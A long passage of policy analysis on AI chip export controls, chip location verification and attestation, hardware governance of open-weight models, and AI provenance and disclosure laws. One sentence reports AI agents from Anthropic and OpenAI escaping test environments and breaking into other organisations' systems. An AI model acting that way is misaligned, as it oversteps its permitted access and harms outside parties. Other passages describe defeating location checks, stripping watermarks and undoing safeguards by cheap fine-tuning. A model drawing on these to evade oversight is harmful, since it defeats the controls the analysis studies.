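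*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may have hastened its release, but officials probably did not write its 132 pages in the few days after the resignation. Before the rule was final, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* called it "long-awaited" and suggested that it could help the department answer its critics.

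### Five countries and their open-model developers

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS says all five have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The 12 million threshold does not apply to this requirement, so a university ordering one eight-chip server would seem to need a licence. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

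Smuggling cases help explain why BIS chose some of these countries. Besides the Singapore case, American prosecutors alleged in November 2025 that a group in Florida had sent chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. There is much less public evidence for including Brazil. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) also questions how BIS picked the five.

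Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, don't need the new country licence as long as the required reports are filed every month, according to Stan. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding its data centres in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for BIS to approve each order. The exclusion covers only the country licence, so the data-centre control still applies if the American company supplies significant computing power to Chinese customers from Malaysia.

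For developers of open-weight models in these countries, the rule's effect depends largely on whether they rent or buy chips. AI Singapore, a national research programme, publishes the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages and builds them largely by training existing open models further. A project like this can rent chips from an American cloud company without a licence of its own, and the 13,000 chip-hours in the fine-tuning example would cost only about $26,000. The rule does not restrict publishing the resulting model.

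A developer that wants its own cluster is worse off. It has to apply for a licence and plan around an uncertain delay, and it may need another licence to buy used servers from a company in the same city. Renting avoids these problems but leaves the developer dependent on American suppliers, which is awkward if a government funded the project to reduce the country's reliance on foreign technology. Designing a local alternative to Nvidia's chips has also become harder, because factories must presume that any advanced processor they make is a controlled AI chip unless certain conditions are met. The rule removes some of the ways designers in these countries could overcome that presumption.

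Developers with a Chinese parent company have fewer options. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese laboratory counts as Chinese under the data-centre control, so any supplier, even an American one, needs a licence to rent it significant computing power. Independent developers in the region could also suffer indirectly. Many of them start from Chinese open-weight models, and if Moonshot and others publish less often, these developers will have to build on older models or switch to another model family.

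### Can BIS enforce it?

BIS has to watch data centres all over the world with a small staff. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security pointed out that a single BIS export control officer covered the whole of Southeast Asia and Australia. An officer who visits a data centre can count the chips, but will find it much harder to establish who is renting them, whether two sites are linked, or whether a customer's supposed recommender system is really one. Remote checks on the chips could help establish some of this, but the rule relies mainly on what companies find out about their own customers.

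BIS also has to interpret a rule it didn't write. BIS said that officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen this happen with a BIS rule. BIS may take longer to resolve unclear points, such as how to add up small customers, if it has to consult those officials.

The threat of penalties may partly make up for the shortage of inspectors. BIS plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and it could respond with import restrictions, stricter licensing for the whole country, or Entity List designations for the companies involved. An established cloud company depends on Nvidia for its next generation of chips and on banks to finance them, so it has good reason to drop a suspicious customer before BIS asks. Nanos and colleagues report that suppliers and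 investors are already pulling back from business connected with China. Penalties are less of a threat to a shell company set up for one illegal shipment, because it has much less to lose, and BIS still has to find it.

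## Checking where chips are and what they run

BIS can't easily check whether an advanced chip is still where its buyer said it would be, but the chip itself could provide some of the evidence. A chip can answer a signal fast enough to prove that it is near a known place, and it can sign a report on the software it has loaded. Congress is close to requiring some kind of location check for exported AI chips. Some researchers would go much further and use chips to govern how people run open-weight models, which would give governments less reason to restrict the release of weights.

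### The Chip Security Act

Rep. Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with members of both parties. As introduced, the House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

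Congressional leaders have since put the act into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed on 3 December (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), and negotiators released the text on 8 December. The bill also contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. The bill is not yet law. The House Rules Committee was due to take it up on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers, according to a Swedish news summary (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026).

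Huizenga set out the duties in detail in June, in the House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), though negotiators may have changed some of them since. Commerce would have to make sure that every AI data-centre chip exported, reexported or transferred abroad has a "chip security mechanism". This means any check that reliably shows whether the chip has gone illegally to a country under a US arms embargo, or to another country that Commerce names. Commerce could accept:

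- periodic audits or stock counts at the site
- signed statements from an American-owned operator, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- location checks based on reply time
- other methods that Commerce finds convincing.

Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company might only have to sign a statement about its data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor has to run location checks. The duties would apply to companies that design and export chips but not to factories that only make them. Chips inside the United States are exempt, as are ordinary processors and chips for home computers.

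| Deadline | What Commerce does | Date if the bill becomes law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Tells Congress which checks it plans to require | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Proposes regulations | September 2027 |
| One year | Issues the final rule and requires the checks | December 2027 |
| Two years | Assesses whether stronger checks are needed | December 2028 |
| Two years after that assessment | Last date for requiring stronger checks, if it wants them | December 2030 |

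The bill has become weaker as it has moved through Congress. The March version required the final rule to make companies tell BIS when a check failed to confirm a chip's location, but under the June version the rule "may include" that duty. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the audits need only be periodic, so an operator who knows the date could move incriminating equipment beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for this reason. Commerce could fix this in its regulations, since periodic audits can also be unannounced.

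The act would cost BIS about $12 million by 2031, for the equivalent of ten more staff, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The office did not estimate what the checks would cost exporters. Exporters already need licences for these chips, so budget rules don't count a new licence condition as a new burden.

### Locating a chip by its reply time

GPS isn't suitable for locating chips because its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and a smuggler can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The main alternative uses "landmark" servers, computers at known locations. A landmark sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took.

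A signal covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and it has to travel out and back. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance d from the landmark is therefore at most

d = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t km

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. Suppose a company has sold chips to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore. The reply would take at least 3 milliseconds, and more likely 8, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. An 8-millisecond reply puts the chip within 800 km of Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. The 8-millisecond reply therefore rules out Hainan and everywhere farther away, though it doesn't show whether the chip is in Kuala Lumpur or Sumatra.

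A cheater can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but the chip can't answer a random question before receiving it. A cautious verifier would also allow for radio links, which carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond, and assume that a chip with a 10-millisecond round trip could be up to 1,500 km away, which still rules out Hainan.

The method works less well near borders. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a chip's reply would have to reach a landmark there within 1.5 milliseconds to show that the chip had not crossed the border. Each millisecond the chip takes to sign its reply adds 100 km to the estimated distance. Using several landmarks helps, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

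A location check doesn't find smuggled chips. Once a chip is in a Chinese data centre, its new owner can stop it from responding. The verifier then knows only that a chip last located in Malaysia has stopped responding, which could also mean it has broken down, so someone has to go and look. A skilled smuggler could hide the chip's absence by extracting its secret key and putting the key on a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would respond in the chip's place with a valid signature and a short delay.

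In another method, which needs no landmarks, machines in the same data centre regularly confirm that their neighbours are still nearby, as an engineer explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. A smuggler would have to move the whole group together to avoid detection, though the method doesn't show where the machines are.

### Feasibility, costs and Nvidia's software

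The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have taken a different view in private. Rep. Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical measures with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

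Foster has an interest in the bill, but Nvidia's own products support his account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the software could show which country a chip is in. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia also says its chips can already gather the data needed for a delay-based check. However, installing Fleet Intelligence is optional, and a smuggler wouldn't do it. A compulsory system would have to work even if a chip's owner tried to defeat it.

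Supporters of the act also point to the scale of smuggling. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* calls current enforcement insufficient and cites $2.5 billion in sales of smuggled chips. Smuggling on that scale is a reason to want better checks, but it doesn't show that delay-based checks would withstand a determined smuggler.

Researchers disagree about the cost. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that setting up a software-only system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". CSET's proposal is more ambitious, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results and a single organisation to keep track of each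 chip's intended location even after several resales. The report also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, since a chip designer would have an interest in not finding its own products in China.

CSET concludes that location checks would help by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive, but that supporters have paid too little attention to the checks' weaknesses. That seems about right. Even a few dozen good leads a year would be valuable to an agency as small as BIS, if it has the people to follow them up.

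Location checks would do little to enforce BIS's November rule on rented computing, because the rule depends on who the customer is. A chip in Norway that ByteDance rents through a subsidiary would pass every location check, because it is where it should be. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly argues that a chip's location is informative only in context.

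### How a chip reports its software

A regulator or customer who wants to know what a chip is running can use remote attestation. Cloud companies already offer it to assure customers that nobody has tampered with a rented machine. It works in four steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the chip's signatures, but only the chip can produce them.
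2. When the machine starts, code built into the chip calculates a fingerprint of the first program it loads. That program does the same for the next one, and so on. Engineers call these fingerprints measurements.
3. The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements and the number, which proves that the report is fresh and not a recording of an old one.
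4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with those of software it trusts. If everything matches, it may send the machine something valuable, such as the key to an encrypted file.

The measurements usually cover system software, not the model. To identify a model, a trusted program has to fingerprint the weights as it loads them and add the result to the report. The verifier then relies on the chip's measurement of the program and the program's fingerprint of the weights.

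Attestation is especially useful for open-weight models. Suppose a hospital pays a hosting company to run a published model. The hospital can download the weights, calculate their fingerprint and confirm that the host is running that exact file, not a cheaper, quantized version. A customer of a closed model can't do this independently, because only the developer has the weights.

The signed report doesn't show how anyone trained the model. If a laboratory distils a rival's model and loads the result on a genuine chip, the report will be as valid as one for a model trained from scratch. The report also doesn't show whether the model is safe, who is using it, or what the same company runs on machines that produce no reports.

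A developer could provide better evidence by attesting the training run. The hardware would sign a record of the starting weights, the training program, the data files and the finished weights. Anyone could then check that a published model came out of that run. But a fingerprint of the data shows only which files the developer used, not what they contained or whether the developer had any right to them. Nobody can retroactively attest the training of models that are already public.

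### Governing open models through hardware

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that nobody can recall weights after publication. A government that wants to control a published model therefore has to act on something other than the weights. Chips are an obvious candidate because they are physical, expensive and made by very few companies.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes the fullest case for this approach. He would let weights circulate and put the safeguards in the chips that run them. He argues that restricting open weights may reduce safety, because people turn to smuggled chips, unofficial copies and providers under weaker rules, where nobody can monitor what they do. He also argues that restrictions would hurt poorer countries, because most governments can't train a leading model but can adapt a published one. He cites a 2024 count that found GPUs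 in public cloud regions in only 30 countries.

Gomes builds on a design called FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. FlexHEG would add a second processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to check and enforce agreed rules. For example, a company could prove that it had trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations without revealing anything else about it. A group of states could share control, so that no government could change the rules alone.

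He proposes starting with three rules. Chips would sign a record of every training run above a set size. The most capable models would run only on approved hardware that prevents unauthorised copying. Chips would have to report regularly that they were following the rules, and would lose some capability if they missed a deadline.

The training record would miss the changes that worry people most. Gomes himself cites research in which ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to weaken a model's safeguards. Suppose each example is 500 tokens long and someone trains a model like Kimi K2 on the set five times. By the formula C = 6ND, that takes

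6 × (32 × 10^9) × 25,000 ≈ 5 × 10^15 operations

which is about 12 seconds of work for one H100. A threshold low enough to catch this would also catch almost every student project. Gomes criticises the European Union's compute thresholds for missing such changes, but his own first rule has the same weakness.

The rule against copying has a different problem, because the models it applied to would no longer really be open. To enforce it, a developer would probably have to encrypt the weights and release the key only to approved chips. People could still download the file, but they couldn't examine or alter the weights without permission. The developer might also lose the published exclusion in American export law, which requires that anyone be free to pass the material on. If one person extracted the decrypted weights and posted them, the restriction would have very little effect.

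Chips could instead refuse to run particular models. But changing a single weight gives the file a new fingerprint, so a list of banned models would be easy to evade. A list of permitted models would be harder to evade, but researchers would need approval to run any model they had fine-tuned.

Many open-weight models also run on hardware that nobody proposes to monitor. Gomes notes that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free programs run compressed versions on home computers. He uses this to show that restricting releases won't work, but it is also a problem for controls on data-centre chips. His approach suits the largest models better. Kimi K2's trillion weights take up about 500 gigabytes even when heavily compressed, far more than an ordinary home computer can hold. Anyone serving such a model to thousands of people needs a data centre,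 where regulators could check the chips.

Gomes replies to such objections that a control doesn't have to stop everyone, as long as it makes evasion harder and more expensive. That standard is fair when the target is a company selling access to a large model, but less reassuring when it is a small group that wants help with one weapon and needs only a few machines. Hardware controls therefore seem more promising for supervising large commercial hosts than as a substitute for deciding carefully which weights to publish.

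The Chip Security Act concerns where chips are and would not create such a system. Its authors ruled out using it to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip. FlexHEG would need new hardware and probably a separate law.

### Security, trust and chips already sold

The June text of the Chip Security Act doesn't direct the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch or a geofence (a limit on where a chip will work). But it doesn't stop the Secretary from requiring one under other export powers, which it expressly leaves in place. It also tells Commerce to study ways of preventing the "unauthorized use" of chips, which could lead to stronger controls later. Nvidia's slogan against chip controls is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the act, replies that it explicitly forbids such features,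 but this overstates the protection in the June text.

Hackers can attack any feature that outsiders can reach. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that location checks could weaken the systems that depend on these chips. The risk depends on what the feature can do. A small program that only answers signals gives an attacker fairly little to exploit, and experts can inspect its code. A processor that can slow down or disable a chip is far more dangerous, because an attacker who took it over could shut down servers at a hospital or power company.

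The privacy risks grow in the same way. A reply-time check reveals roughly how far away a chip is without reading its data, although Commerce could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user. Attestation could reveal which model a newspaper or an opposition party is running. To guard against this, Gomes wants several parties to approve any enforcement action, with tamper-evident logs, independent audits and rules that expire unless renewed. These are good safeguards, but they require governments to share control over chips with their rivals, and the United States and China seem unlikely to agree to that soon.

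Foreign buyers may not trust even a modest check. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. When Congress moved to put the three chip measures into the defence bill, Beijing denounced US chip curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). Buyers in friendly countries might also hesitate to depend on a chip that another government could switch off. If enough of them turned to Huawei, the United States would lose sales and know less about where advanced computing is going. The June text allows Commerce to waive the requirements only if they unduly burden American companies and conflict with national security, and if Commerce's other powers have failed to deal with competition from unchecked foreign chips.

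Chips without an internet connection need other methods. Supporters of the act would audit these chips on site, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Gomes suggests a licence that the chip checks by itself and that someone renews periodically, in person if necessary. Military sites might not accept either method from a foreign supplier.

The act would also do little about chips already sold. Its requirement applies when somebody exports, reexports or transfers a chip, so it would cover chips already in a Malaysian data centre only if they moved or changed hands. It would not cover smuggled chips already in China. A software check could perhaps work on some older chips, but their owners would have to install it.

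Gomes compares the problem to phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals, where governments set stricter standards for new production and tolerated old equipment until it wore out. This is a reasonable plan for chips, which companies tend to replace after several years. But the transition would leave many unmonitored chips in use for years, and developers keep finding ways to run more capable models on the same hardware.

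## Duties to record and disclose where a model came from

Hardware can confirm which model file a chip has loaded but not how the model was trained, so regulators mostly rely on records that developers write themselves. The European Union has required such records since August 2025. The US Congress has introduced bills but has not yet passed any. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries have drafted a list of components to record for AI systems. California requires developers to mark what their models produce, which works for a hosted service but works poorly for published weights.

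### The EU's four duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to anyone who develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the EU market under their own name, even for free or from outside the EU, so it covers posting weights where Europeans can download them. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, 30 times that threshold.

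Article 53 of the Act gives the provider of such a model four duties:

| Duty | Content | Who sees it | Does an open-source model escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Architecture, training methods, data sources, training compute, energy use, test results | EU and national regulators, on request | Yes |
| Information for downstream builders | Abilities, limits, technical requirements, type and origin of the data | Companies building on the model | Yes |
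| Copyright policy | How the provider follows EU copyright law, including website owners' refusals to let others mine their content | Varies, since the Act requires a policy but not its publication | No |
| Summary of training content | The main sources of training data, on the Commission's template | Everyone | No |

The technical documentation is the most complete provenance record, because the provider has to explain where it got its data and how it selected and cleaned it. The public summary is much less detailed. Under the template, providers list the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small companies can list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

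The template requires two disclosures that help trace a model's origin. A provider that modified an earlier general-purpose model must name that model, and a provider that trained on another model's outputs must name the other model if it is on the market. So a laboratory that distilled Claude would have to disclose this publicly before offering the resulting model in Europe. Few laboratories will admit to distillation that broke a rival's terms of service. But the Commission could punish a false summary if technical tests of the model's origin could expose it.

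### Which open models escape, and why the exemption stops

Article 53(2) exempts open-source models from the first two duties. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The developer doesn't have to publish the training data or code, so the EU's definition of "open-source" covers many models that are only open-weight.

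More models fail to qualify for the open-source exemption because of their licence than because of the required disclosures. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model doesn't qualify if its licence allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or restricts use once a company has a certain number of users, or if the developer charges for access. Meta's Llama models don't qualify because their licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

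Kimi K2 is a closer case. Its licence requires very large commercial products, such as those with more than 100 million monthly users, to display the model's name. The guidelines accept a duty to give credit but reject restrictions triggered by user numbers, and here user numbers trigger the duty to give credit. The term should probably pass, since large companies can still use the model freely if they give credit.

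The Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble) justify the exemption on the ground that open release already makes a model fairly transparent. The other two duties still apply because, according to the recitals, published weights reveal little about the training data or how the developer respected copyright. The transparency argument is sound for the architecture but weaker for training methods, compute and test results. A developer can keep those last three private and still qualify for the exemption, and nobody can reliably reconstruct them from the weights.

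The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Providers of these models have all four duties, and must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 4 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold, while training Kimi K2 took less than a third of the threshold amount.

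Ending the exemption there makes sense, because publishing a model makes it easier to inspect but no less dangerous. The duty to protect the model from theft suits open-weight models poorly, since anyone can download the weights. The EU's code of practice, a set of voluntary commitments for complying with the Act, ends the security measures once a developer publishes the weights. It also waives them for a closed model that is less capable than a published one, much as 4E091 tried to do in American export law.

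### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Thousands of people publish altered versions of open models. The European Commission's guidelines treat a modifier as a new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. Without this limit, a student who fine-tuned Kimi K2 on Portuguese recipes would need a copyright policy and a summary of training content.

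For Kimi K2, the threshold of a third of the original training compute is about 10^24 operations. A company that trains the model further on 100 billion tokens uses about 1.9 × 10^22 operations, or 0.6 percent of the original compute, so it doesn't become a provider. When the number of active parameters stays the same, the test amounts to comparing token counts. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need to train it on more than 5 trillion to become a provider, which is far more than almost any fine-tuning uses.

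Under the guidelines, modifiers who don't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it should use a fallback threshold of a third of 10^25 operations if that model poses systemic risk, and otherwise a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. If the company used 200 billion tokens, its modification would take 3.8 × 10^22 operations, which is over the lower fallback threshold but only 1.3 percent of Kimi K2's original compute. Open-source developers are exempt from documenting their compute, so someone who builds on an obscure model could become a provider just because the original developer published so little. Anyone who can find the number of parameters and training tokens can avoid this by using them to estimate the original compute.

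Anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only the modification, including any new training data, and can use the open-source exemption if the modified model qualifies.

Like other compute thresholds, this test does not cover someone who removes a model's safeguards with a few seconds of fine-tuning. The guidelines call the one-third figure indicative, so the Commission could treat a small but dangerous modification differently. But a modifier who reads the guidelines would reasonably expect the Commission not to intervene.

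If a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market and another company puts the model into a product there anyway, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider, however little it changed the model. This affects open-weight models because some licences, including the one for Llama 4's image-reading models, withhold permission from users based in the EU.

### Enforcement since August 2026

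The four duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise anyone for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order providers to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

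Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Cases like these may reveal little about how strictly the Commission will assess an open-weight developer's training summary. An order to withdraw a model can't remove weights that people have already downloaded.

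### AI bills of materials

Software companies already keep software bills of materials, which list the components in their products. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, a company can look up which of its products contain it. An AI bill of materials would extend the list to models and datasets. If researchers found a hidden behaviour in a published model, a hospital could check whether any of its systems were built on that model, even if the model had been fine-tuned two or three times since.

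In 2026 the G7's cybersecurity agencies, including the American agency CISA, published guidance with 48 fields for such a list. They call the fields "minimum elements" in the title but say in the document that they are "not mandatory". In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object that a minimum nobody has to meet can't serve as a baseline. They also find fields such as "security controls" and "model input-output properties" too open-ended, since two companies could fill them in quite differently. This would be a serious problem for a legal requirement, but less of one for a voluntary checklist.

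Friedman and Leiserson propose a shorter list as a starting point. The table shows most of that list filled in for an invented company, Lakeside Health, that fine-tunes Kimi K2 to answer questions about medical guidelines and publishes the resulting model. A customer that builds the model into a product would keep this entry with the ordinary list of the product's software.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
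| Model name and version | Lakeside Guidelines 1.2, 3 November 2026 |
| Model identifier | Address of the model's page on Hugging Face |
| Integrity reference | Fingerprint of the weight files |
| Model licence | Modified MIT licence, carried over from Kimi K2 |
| Model supplier | Hugging Face, where the customer downloaded the model |
| Model origin | Lakeside Health, Ohio |
| Model lineage | Kimi K2, from Moonshot AI, with the fingerprint of the copy used |
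| Supporting documentation | Lakeside's model card and test results |
| Dataset name and version | Lakeside Questions, 1 September 2026 |
| Dataset location and licence | Private, owned by Lakeside |
| Sensitivity of the data | Commercially sensitive, no patient records |
| Data supplier | A contractor in Ohio |
| Data origin | Public medical guidelines, with answers drafted by an AI model. **Unknown:** which one |
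| Data used to train Kimi K2 | **Unknown:** Moonshot has not published a list of sources |

A buyer who checked only the origin field would miss the Chinese model named under lineage. The provenance standard that House committees have proposed would have to specify whether the origin field or the lineage field determines where a model came from.

The two unknowns are useful too. Friedman and Leiserson want companies to record missing information as "known unknowns", because many large developers treat their training data as a trade secret and gaps will be common. In this example, the contractor may have trained Lakeside's model on the answers of a closed model whose terms forbid it. A customer who sees the gap can ask about it before buying.

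Some fields in the table are hard to fill in. Friedman and Leiserson say that data origin, data lineage, country of origin and processing history need more work before anyone can standardise them. For example, a dataset drawn from the whole web has no single country of origin. Different companies may also shorten the same model's name in different ways, which is one reason to include a fingerprint.

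### What must exist before a mandate

Software bills of materials spread after the software industry, security experts and open-source developers agreed on a short list of necessary fields, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration published in 2021. Friedman and Leiserson argue that AI needs the same kind of agreement before governments require a complete list. The file formats SPDX and CycloneDX can already describe models and datasets, but AI still lacks a consensus on which facts everyone must record, as well as shared vocabularies and tools that fill in the fields automatically. Without these, each customer may demand a different list, and suppliers may oppose the whole idea.

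In CyberScoop's *A case for how to shape ‘ingredient lists’ for AI models*, Friedman said he feared a "fire, ready, aim" situation in which everyone did slightly different things. He also described a chicken-and-egg problem in which suppliers don't provide the data because nobody asks for it, and nobody asks because suppliers don't provide it.

The memo proposes starting with a looser duty. Government contracts or industry rules could require a company to know what is in its own AI products, without prescribing a format or making it share the list. The payment card industry's security standard already requires an inventory of software components in roughly this way. Customers could then ask suppliers specific questions. For example, under a 2023 law, American government contractors face a requirement to certify that they don't use chips from three named Chinese companies, and a buyer could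 ask a similar question about models.

A weakness of this plan is that outsiders never see the internal list and have to trust the company's attestation. Friedman and Leiserson reply that contract law and penalties for false claims would discourage lying, if the requirements are clear enough. Those remedies work best against a contractor that has signed an agreement. Someone who posts weights for free has no contract with the people who download them, and may have no reason to compile a list. A company that builds a product on those weights would then have to compile one from whatever the original developer chose to publish.

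### Disclosure bills in Congress

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a federal disclosure duty somewhat like the EU's. Reps. Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced it on 26 March as H.R. 8094, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have a year to write the rules, which would apply 90 days later.

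A developer would have to publish some information and submit more to the FTC. The rules would cover the sources, size and composition of the training data, the compute used, the model's past edits, its intended uses and known risks, and its test results in areas such as medicine, elections and weapons. The developer could redact details to protect security, as long as it identified and justified each redaction. The FTC would treat violations as unfair or deceptive business practices.

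The duty would apply to a company that provides a foundation model if the model meets any one of four tests:

- it performs well at tasks that could pose a significant risk, for example to security or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so
- it has more than 10 million monthly users
- people download it more than 10 million times a month
- the company used more than 10^26 operations to train it, including later fine-tuning.

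The first test could be the broadest for open-weight developers, because it covers what a model could do after easy modification, and anyone can modify published weights.

The bill exempts "a fully open-source model" from all of these rules but doesn't define the term. If it means a model published with its training code and data, few well-known models would qualify, and Kimi K2 would not. If it means any model with a free licence and public weights, most important open-weight models would be exempt. The download test supports the narrower meaning, because Congress would have little reason to count downloads if every freely downloadable model were exempt.

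On that reading, the bill's exemption is harder to qualify for than the EU's but waives more duties. A developer that publishes all its training data would have no further duties, which is reasonable because anyone can inspect the data, but one that publishes only weights would still have all of them. On the wider reading, the bill would waive the data summary for the models whose data outsiders can't see, and the EU kept its summary duty to prevent that.

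The rule for derivative models also has a gap. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a company that builds on another covered model must describe its own significant changes, but it must link to the base model's disclosures only "if the base model is in compliance". An American company that builds on a Chinese model whose developer has disclosed nothing to the FTC therefore doesn't have to name that model under this provision. The FTC could close the gap with a rule requiring developers to name the base model of every derivative.

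Senators announced a later bill on 24 September. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) names the sponsors as Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford. The bill would also have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for "certain AI companies". How much it adds to H.R. 8094 will depend on how it defines those companies and whether it exempts open models.

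### California's duty to mark outputs

California's AI Transparency Act, which regulates the pictures and recordings that models produce, took effect on 2 August 2026. The state then rewrote it through SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) lists as law from 30 September 2026. SB 1000 was an urgency measure, so it took effect immediately.

Developers of generative AI must put a "latent disclosure", a hidden mark that software can read, in the images, video and audio that their systems create or alter. The rule does not cover text. The mark contains the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier. It must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". Developers must also offer a free tool for reading the marks or direct users to someone else's. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for developers.

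The original act applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026), so the duty now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California. That seems to include a hobbyist who fine-tunes an image model and posts the weights.

A company that runs a hosted image generator can comply fairly easily, because its server adds the mark before sending the picture to the user. With an open-weight model, the user runs every step. The first public code for the image model Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, added an invisible watermark after generating the picture, and users could turn it off by deleting one line of code. Developers can instead train a model so that the watermark comes from the weights. This kind of watermark is harder to remove, but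 someone who has the weights can train the model further until the watermark disappears.

Even hosted services can't always make marks that last. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the bill's author accepts that some marking methods do not yet survive file compression, added noise or deliberate attacks.

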